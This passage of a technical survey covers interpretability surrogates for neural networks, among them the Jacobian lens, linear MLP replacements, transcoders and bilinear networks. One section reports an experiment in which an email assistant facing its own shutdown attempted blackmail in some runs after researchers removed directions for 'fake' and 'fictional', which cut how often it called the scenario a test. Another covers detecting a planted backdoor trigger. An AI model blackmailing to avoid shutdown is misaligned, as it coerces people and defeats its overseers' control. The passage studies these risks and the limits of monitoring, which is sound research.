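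Satkiewicz and colleagues have broader evidence from image classifiers. They softened the on–off switching of ReLUs, then replaced ordinary derivatives with frozen matrices in four existing explanation procedures. The replacement gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures such as an explanation's stability and faithfulness to the model.

### One matrix for many prompts

The average of the matrices from several prompts is no longer exact, but it is a fixed map that researchers can test on new prompts. Atad and colleagues averaged their tensors over three examples of a relation, such as the one between a teacher and a school, and applied the average to new words. On most relations, the average matched the answers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, more often than an earlier linear method did. On others, including the relation between occupations and ages, it did little better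 than guessing.

The Jacobian lens applies averaging to much larger models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. In contrast to Golden, they use the true Jacobian, which includes the effects of changing gates and attention:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

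Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in the first shifts the second. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they skip all the remaining layers and apply the matrix instead:

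lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the weight matrix that normally produces the logits. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, on average across contexts.

An averaged map can be inexact for every input. If GELU received the inputs 1 and −1 equally often, the average of its true slopes would be 0.5. The map y = 0.5x gives 0.5 at x = 1, where GELU gives 0.841, and −0.5 at x = −1, where GELU gives −0.159.

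The Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token poorly. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with two older methods: the logit lens, which applies W_U directly to a middle layer, and the tuned lens, which first applies a map fitted to match the model's final output. Of the three, the Jacobian lens agreed least with the model's predictions through most of the layers.

They consider this an advantage because they want to find intermediate steps. They tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably in all six, while the tuned lens tended to show the eventual output instead. Averaging over as few as ten texts was enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform both other methods. Freezing the attention proportions while computing the derivatives made little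 difference to the readings.

This is a clear case in which the surrogate with the closest outputs is the least informative about the steps in between.

### Testing the readings by intervention

To test whether the model uses the concepts that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues changed activations in the running model. Each token has its own lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. To exchange a source concept s for a target concept t, they measure how much of the two vectors v_s and v_t an activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

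h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where V = [v_s v_t] and c = V†h

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, extracts the two amounts c, and σ swaps them. The remaining layers then run as usual with all their nonlinear steps, so the outcome doesn't depend on how accurately the averaged matrix approximates those layers. It would depend on that if the researchers made the change in a linear surrogate.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

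The vector for "ant" might contain some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

The same vector can also affect several tasks. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps failed more often where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model processes small numbers in some other way or represents them in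 directions that don't match the lens vectors.

In another experiment, the researchers built a probe direction for the intermediate concept in 90 prompts without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that imply the same concept. They then split this direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's lens components at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what this kind of probe detects may therefore have little influence on the model's answer.

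The lens can also show a concept that isn't affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered as if the passage were French. But the swap had no effect when the model was asked to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish, even though the lens showed "Spanish" in that task as well as the others.

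In another test, the model continued text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters. It broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers changed nothing. When asked directly how many characters were in a line, the model answered 46, and number tokens appeared in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. So a concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task, and the model can use information that the lens doesn't show.

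### From linear versions to safety findings

A refusal rate calculated from frozen matrices equals the model's own refusal rate, because each matrix reproduces an output the model has already produced. The matrices are more useful for explaining a single reply. They split a logit exactly into contributions from the input tokens, though the split depends on which terms the analyst chose to freeze. To show that one of these tokens caused a refusal, the analyst still has to change the token and run the full model again.

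The Jacobian lens can suggest what a model represents, and interventions can test whether that representation affects its output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with an email assistant based on Sonnet 4.5 that receives messages about an executive's affair and the same executive's plan to shut the assistant down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 such tokens from the activations, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

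The unmodified model attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs, which still allows a true rate of up to about 1.7% on these prompts. The 7% rate comes from a version with 28 directions removed, which nobody deploys. The experiment supports the claim that these directions help suppress blackmail in the unmodified model in this scenario. It does not show that the model would attempt blackmail in 7% of real situations, because removing the directions may not have the same effect as a situation that the model represents as real. In most of the modified runs, the model still declined and gave ethical reasons.

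A clean lens reading is not enough to show that a concept or computation is absent. The lens has one vector per token, so it may miss a concept that has no single-token name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The line-width test also shows that a model can carry out a well-practised computation without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might escape detection in the same way if training had reinforced it enough, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

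## Simplified versions and their errors on new data

A researcher can fit one simple formula to examples from many inputs, replace part of the network with it, and measure how much worse the network predicts. The error is often small on data that resembles the examples but can be much larger on other data, and researchers can't detect this from the average error on familiar data.

### Fitting a map to one layer

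Fitting a linear map to a network differs from deleting its nonlinearities because the fitted map depends on the inputs. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 10), deleting the ReLUs always gives 6x − 50. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, the line with the smallest average squared error is y = 1.37x − 1.39, which accounts for 88% of the variance in the output. At x = 4, this line gives 4.09, close to the network's 4, while the version without ReLUs gives −26. But at x = 20, outside the range used for fitting, the line gives 26 and the network gives 70. If the inputs had stopped at 10, the fitted line would have been y = x, which matches the network exactly on that range but leaves out the second neuron.

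Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted such maps to the MLPs of six language models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer, Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model, recorded every vector x that entered the MLP and every vector y that left it, and chose W and b to minimise

Σ ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

This method is called ridge regression. The second term, with λ = 0.01, penalizes large weights. Balogh then replaced that one MLP with the map, left all other layers unchanged, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

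| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer tested | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

The increase in perplexity depends heavily on the model. Replacing the MLP in layer 0 multiplies the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B by six but raises that of GPT-2 Large by only 1.77%. Balogh suspects this is because the MLP in GPT-2 works on the result of attention, while Pythia computes the two in parallel. The sweep covers only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models, and it leaves out the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. Balogh writes that every model has middle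 layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but the smallest increases among the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B were 8.6% and 7.4%.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A 0.38% rise in perplexity therefore adds 0.0038 nats per token to the loss, and a 513% rise adds 1.81 nats. If the original model had written the test text, this added loss would equal the KL divergence per token. Over 500 tokens, even the replacement with the smallest rise in the table would then add up to 1.9 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would allow the probability of an event to change by 97 percentage points. On text that people wrote, the rise in loss does not measure a distance between the models. A simplified model can have the same loss as the original, or a lower one, and still give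 different answers.

### Which tokens need the nonlinearity

A linear map raises the loss much more at some positions than at others. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise is 0.003 nats, but at one position in 20 the loss rises by more than 0.45 nats, which means the probability of the correct token falls by over a third.

Balogh tried to find these positions in advance with a gate, a small classifier that uses the activations to choose between the MLP and the map. In GPT-2, gates sent 25–56% of positions through the map and raised perplexity by less than 1%. But they were poor at identifying which positions needed the MLP. Given one position that needed it and one that did not, a gate in GPT-2 Medium ranked them correctly 54–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perplexity rose so little mainly because the map does little harm at most positions.

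At first the gates seemed to separate function words, such as "the", from content words, but a larger test on 50,000 tokens did not support this explanation. Thirteen features, including a word's frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in cost.

Balogh also listed the 221 tokens for which the map at layer 12 was most clearly harmful, with an average cost above 0.05 nats over at least ten occurrences. Of these, 149 appeared in a second set of Wikipedia articles. Only 47 stayed above the threshold, and for 40 the map did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's cost in the two sets was close to zero, at 0.041. In LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages, 100 of the tokens appeared and 22 stayed above the threshold, with a correlation of −0.062. The cost for "side", for example, fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

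Part of this decline is a selection effect. Tokens picked for a high average over a few occurrences will include some that were high by chance, and those will drop in any new sample. Even so, an auditor cannot list the words on which this simplified layer is reliable, because the same word needs the nonlinearity in one sentence and not in another. Balogh also found no reliable regions among the activations. After sorting them into 20 clusters at each of three layers, he found that every cluster contained both positions that needed the nonlinearity and positions that did not.

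### Several layers at once

In Balogh's tests on GPT-2 Medium, replacing twelve MLPs with linear maps at once raised perplexity far more than the single-layer results suggest. Replacing any one MLP between layers 4 and 15 raised it by less than 3%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve would raise perplexity by at most 43%, but it rose by 246%. A likely reason is that each map receives the slightly wrong outputs of the maps before it, which differ from the activations used to fit it.

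Further training repairs some of the damage. Balogh replaced the MLP in each of layers 10 to 13 with a map, froze the four maps, and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Four maps, no further training | +17.9% | +36.7% |
| After 200 training steps | −1.0% | +23.7% |
| After 2,000 training steps | −10.2% | +38.6% |

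On Wikipedia text, the simplified model ends up better than the original, which Balogh takes as evidence that the four MLPs were harmful. A control weakens this reading, because the same amount of training with all MLPs intact lowered perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the version with four maps after it had trained for longer. Only a version that blended the MLPs with the maps did better than this control, at 17.3%.

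The results on fiction are more important for transfer. Before any additional training, the linear maps had already raised perplexity on fiction by 36.7%, about twice as much as on the type of text used to fit them. Balogh nevertheless attributes the decline on fiction to the additional training on Wikipedia, not to the maps. There is no fiction result for the control, so the later rows don't show how much of the decline each one caused.

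A better score is also no sign that a surrogate follows the original, since a copy that predicts better must predict differently. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the two properties separately. The experiments trained small networks to predict a number, then fitted a linear surrogate g to the outputs of each network f and scored its fidelity:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

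For medical insurance costs, the surrogate captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. It explained only 67% of the variance in the real costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The 8% of variance that the surrogate missed evidently accounted for much of the network's accuracy.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and tested on the lowest and highest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 on incomes within the training range and fell to 0.289 on the lowest incomes. It stayed near 0.65 on the highest incomes, but there the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, because the network had become much less accurate. That favors the surrogate for predicting prices, but a safety auditor needs a surrogate that also reproduces the deployed model's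 mistakes.

### Quadratic approximations

A quadratic approximation can follow a nonlinearity more closely than a linear one. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to an MLP with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of several, which lets them calculate the approximation from the weights and the inputs' means and covariances, without running the network on examples. They chose Gaussian inputs so that the approximation would reflect the network more than the peculiarities of a dataset.

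The best linear approximation β · x + α has

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)) and α = E[f(x)] − β · E[x]

E is an average, and Cov is a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The covariance between the inputs and the network's output is the difficult term. For normally distributed inputs, Stein's lemma reduces it to the average slope of each neuron's activation function, which has a known formula for ReLU and GELU. A quadratic approximation uses the same method but adds all products of two inputs as extra inputs.

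For a single ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best-fitting line is 0.40 + 0.5x, and the best-fitting quadratic is 0.20 + 0.5x + 0.20x². The line explains 73% of the output's variance and the quadratic explains 97%.

| Input | ReLU | Best line | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
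| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

Fewer than one input in a million lies beyond ±5, so the large errors there hardly affect the 97%. These errors grow with the square of the input. For an input of 10, the quadratic gives 25 instead of 10.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a small ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits. Their quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, measured on artificial inputs with the same averages and covariances as the digits. To see whether the approximations hold for unusual images, they designed an attack using only the linear approximation. They removed from the test images the ten directions, out of 784, that this approximation depends on. Removing four brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

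Belrose and Rigg conclude that the approximations capture how the network behaves outside its training data. The attack supports that conclusion for the directions they removed. A suspected weakness is easy to check on the original network, unlike a claim that the network has no weaknesses.

The method is hard to apply to language models. Digit images have 784 inputs, which give 307,720 pairwise products. That was too many to solve for the exact quadratic, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler solution and improved it by training. An MLP with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairwise products. Each added quadratic layer also doubles the polynomial's degree, so two layers give degree four. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work.

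### GPT-2 without normalization

Normalization is a nonlinearity worth removing because it affects every attribution to the output. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit while holding the normalization divisor fixed. These estimates were off by 49% of the average effect, while the error is zero in their version of the model without normalization.

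Heimersheim (2024) first removed normalization from GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Fixing all the divisors at once left the loss permanently above 20 nats, compared with about 3 normally, but fixing them gradually brought it to within 0.05 nats of the loss of a control model with the same training. Heimersheim estimates that this gap is equivalent to using a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

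Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, the loss rose from 2.37 to 2.40. The filter removed passages containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the web pages used for the additional training. On the unfiltered Pile, the modified model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original and 2.47 for a control that had the same training but kept its normalization.

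A few passages cause this jump. The median loss barely changes, and 99.9% of tokens have losses below 49 nats, so the remaining 0.1% must average more than 100,000 nats each. The surrogate matches the original almost everywhere but fails completely on a few inputs unlike those in its additional training. Testing on the usual text would not have revealed these failures, because that text contains no such inputs.

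The surrogate can also predict ordinary text well while working differently inside. Earlier researchers had found "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP. These neurons have large outgoing weights, but directly they change all logits by nearly the same amount, which the softmax cancels. When active, they also lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases the final normalization's divisor and shrinks all the logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88% in a choice between the two. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. With a fixed divisor, the neurons have no such effect.

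Baroni and colleagues tested the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium by holding each at its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model. The effect was weaker in the control with additional training, so training alone accounts for part of the change. The effect disappeared in the version without normalization.

That version predicts OpenWebText slightly better than the original, with a loss of 2.76 instead of 2.81. But it is more often overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The claim that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it is unsure is thus true of GPT-2 Medium but false of its close copy. Someone who studied only the copy would not find the mechanism, and someone who monitored these neurons in the copy would learn nothing about its confidence. Heimersheim had written that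 nobody knew whether insights from such a model would carry over to the original, and the finding about these neurons does not carry over between the two.

### Controlled tests with brackets and code

In GPT-2, nobody knows exactly which texts count as new or what the right internal algorithm is. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using transformers trained on an artificial language of nested brackets. A model reads a sequence such as "( [ ] { }" and must predict which bracket closes next. The language has 20 bracket types, and the 200,000 training sequences nest them up to ten deep. The transformers have two layers, with one attention head each and a residual stream of 32 numbers.

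The trained models resemble an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention. Attention computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier one, and scores an earlier position by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. They simplified this step in three ways:

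- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. They kept only the strongest few, using 1,000 training sequences to find them.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the centre of the nearest group of similar vectors, again found on training sequences.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. It requires no data.

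They then compared each simplified model with the original on sequences that differed increasingly from the training data. A bracket structure is the order of opening and closing brackets without their types, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. One test set used structures from training with different bracket types, others used new structures, and the hardest used brackets nested up to 20 deep. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

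The original models were almost perfectly accurate on both familiar and new structures, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. An SVD simplification with only four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures, but diverged considerably on new ones. Simplifying by clustering produced the same pattern. A researcher who relied on either simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. Even with eight dimensions, the SVD version did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

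One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. On that set, the original often gave the correct bracket the highest score but also spread attention over other positions. If the correct position scores 4 points above each of 10 others, softmax gives it 85% of the attention. With 100 others, it gives it 35%. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases, so the simplified version doesn't show the original's weakness.

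Both errors are serious for safety. If a simplified version of a model underestimates how well a skill generalises, an auditor may conclude that the model cannot apply a dangerous skill in a new setting. If the simplified version overestimates it, an auditor may trust a safeguard, such as recognising a disguised harmful request, that fails in the deployed model.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures of SVD and clustering. First, the directions and groups came from training data, so they may omit features that matter only on new data. Including unusual inputs in the fit might help with this, if the researcher knows which ones. Second, SVD keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, so it may drop a feature that varies little but is essential. In the bracket models, the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd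 or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths.

They repeated the test with four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time with SVD and, where the original model was correct, measured how often the simplified model made the same prediction. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not fall noticeably on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

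The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program. One head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Most of this error would not show in an average over all characters.

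These models are tiny, and the experiments simplify only one attention head at a time. The later results of Balogh, Eshbaugh, and Baroni and colleagues on unfamiliar data fit the same pattern, but those studies did not repeat the experiment.

### Deploying the analysable computation

If the trouble is that people analyse one computation and deploy another, a developer could deploy the analysable one. Some researchers therefore train models from the start with operations that are easier to analyse. The main example is the bilinear layer:

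Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gated MLPs in Llama have the same form, except that they apply Swish to one of the lists. Without Swish, every output is a sum of products of two inputs. For example, a neuron that multiplies x₁ + 2x₂ by x₁ − x₂ computes x₁² + x₁x₂ − 2x₂². These coefficients come directly from the weights and are correct for every input, so no fitting or test data is necessary. Attention can take a similar form if the product of two sets of scores replaces the softmax. Models built entirely from such parts are called tensor networks because a tensor, a multidimensional table of coefficients, describes each part completely.

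Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked up to four bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs. They also found a way to simplify such a network using only its weights. In a three-layer model, they could discard about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. They proved that the simplified coefficient table differs from the original by at most a chosen fraction of its size, but they do not yet have a bound on how much the model's loss can change. The SVD in the bracket experiments had no comparable guarantee for its coefficients, since its directions depended on the training sequences.

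Comparing two models from their weights also becomes possible. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a similarity between the coefficient tables A and B of two tensor networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

The angle brackets stand for the average product of the two models' outputs over normally distributed inputs, which can be calculated exactly from the weights. Each ‖·‖ is the square root of that average when both outputs come from the same model. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 only if the models compute the same function up to a positive factor. Differences in weights that leave the function unchanged do not lower the score.

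The researchers tested this on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. During training on house numbers, they started to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The trigger soon worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly a method separated the models before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two periods from the average similarity within each period.

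| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best when the auditor knows the trigger, which an auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't. Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger and showed which output was affected, but it requires an earlier version of the model and does not reveal the trigger. Any score below 1 is an average, so, like an average KL, it can miss a large difference on a rare input.

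Knowing all the coefficients of a deep model is also different from understanding it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that bilinear attention is a polynomial of degree five. Adding a bilinear layer after it raises the degree to ten, so a model with twelve such pairs has a degree of up to a trillion. Their method avoids writing out this polynomial by working through the layers one at a time. Their largest demonstration is a language model with two attention layers, where the similarity score revealed changes during training that other measures showed less clearly. They acknowledge that they have demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

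The performance loss from these designs looks modest at the sizes tested so far. The house-number networks of Dooms and colleagues scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below comparable ReLU networks, although the accuracy is described as equal in the paper's summary. Dooms and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that transformers with bilinear layers learn about 6% less efficiently from the same data.

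Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text. The version with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than a standard design to reach the same loss. Nearly all of this difference came from the attention. Riggs gives a wider personal estimate, from 15% worse to 10% better, because the comparison was imperfect. For example, the bilinear attention had more parameters. Smaller versions, about the size of GPT-2 Small, also did much worse than their standard counterparts, possibly because Riggs started from settings tuned for standard attention. The models also normalized their queries and keys, so a small part of each model was not a tensor network.

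It is an open question whether the loss of efficiency stays small in models hundreds of times larger. Riggs doubts that developers would use the design for their leading models if it were 50% less efficient, and sees more promise in smaller models for single tasks that demand high reliability, such as driving a car. A model with this design would have no gap between the simplified and the original operations, but developers would still have to choose a numerical precision to run it at.

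## Trained replacements for parts of the model

Most language models in use have ordinary MLPs, in which many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This makes the computation hard to follow, so researchers study a replacement model, a copy with transcoders in place of the MLPs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders this way to trace circuits in language models. A mechanism found in the copy may be missing from the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists a "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

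### Full and local replacement models

A transcoder has far more units, called features, than the MLP has neurons, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the MLP output at its own layer. The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* let it contribute to the MLP outputs at all later layers too:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

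ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ imitates the MLP's output y_ℓ. E and D are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises

Σ over layers ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ over features tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i)

The first term penalises errors in the imitation, and the second penalises active features. D_i stands for all the outgoing weights of feature i, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c.

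They trained such transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

The full replacement model uses ŷ_ℓ in place of every MLP output and runs attention as usual. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but here it receives activations that its own earlier errors have altered. Errors can therefore build up from layer to layer, as they probably did when Balogh replaced twelve MLPs with linear maps.

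The local replacement model avoids this for one prompt at a time. Researchers run the original model on the prompt, record the error y − ŷ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention proportions and normalization divisors at their recorded values. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly.

This match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well. Its error terms would contain the entire MLP output. The local replacement can differ from the original model when the MLP's input changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 7 on the original prompt and its transcoder outputs 5, so the error term is 2. If an altered input makes the MLP output 10 and the transcoder 6, the local replacement still adds 2 and gives 8 instead of 10.

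The features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from tokens, error terms and earlier features, which researchers draw as an attribution graph. They then remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves about a tenth of the original nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Agreement of 50% and of 98.7%

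For the 18-layer model, the best full replacement matched the original's most probable next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers drew the prompts from varied text but kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably have been higher if they had included the easy tokens.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% top-token agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, which corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts. The paper studies programs that store facts about a user between conversations. The model has to extract facts, decide what to do with each one, and later answer questions from the stored facts. Mao and colleagues tested 50 prompts for each task and compared the top token at a single position, where a fixed format had already set up the start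 of the answer. For the decision task, the only options were to add, update, delete or do nothing.

The two results differ in model, transcoder and prompts, so they don't show that one method is better. Mao and colleagues don't say whether their replacement included error terms in this test. With error terms and frozen attention, agreement would be complete apart from rounding. Even with a 98.7% chance of agreement at each token, the chance of matching throughout a 100-token reply would be only 27% if the errors were independent.

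In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found that switching off the ten most important features for the decision task lowered the probability of the chosen token by 26 percentage points more than switching off random features did. For fact extraction, the gap was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the high agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason for the missing effect. But a transcoder can reproduce an output while dividing the computation differently from the model, and ten features may be too few to show an effect. In the 8B model, switching off 100 features instead of ten raised the gap for extraction from 22 to 36 points.

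### Copying a part and preserving the whole

Reconstruction measures how closely a new part copies the output of the old one, while replacement measures how closely the whole model behaves like the original with the new part in place. Suppose an MLP outputs two independent numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the second. A copy that gets the first number right but always gives the average for the second leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, yet it loses all the information that later layers use. A copy that gets the second right but always gives the average for the first leaves 99% unexplained and doesn't change the model's answer.

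Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar reversal in Gemma 3 4B. Instead of using transcoders, they kept the MLPs' own neurons and set all but the most active ones to zero. On its own, this did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They then trained a linear map to correct the output of each pruned MLP. This brought the KL below that of transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much higher. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison may favour the neurons somewhat, because the linear map's training objective included the KL, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction.

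Attribution graphs have their own "replacement score", which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error terms. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and ordinary transcoders scored 0.37. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons did worse on this score than one family of transcoders that they had beaten on KL. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore make either method look better.

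None of the three measures directly tests how a part responds to a change in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the Jacobians, or tables of derivatives, of one MLP and its transcoder. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely resembled a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. They also trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starting points. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder.

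A feature that depends on the random starting point of training is weak evidence about the model, but a feature that resembles a neuron can be much stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of features that resemble neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The other features may still be useful, since transcoders often had a feature for a specific two-word phrase when no single neuron did. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these additional concepts.

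### Testing a mechanism on the original

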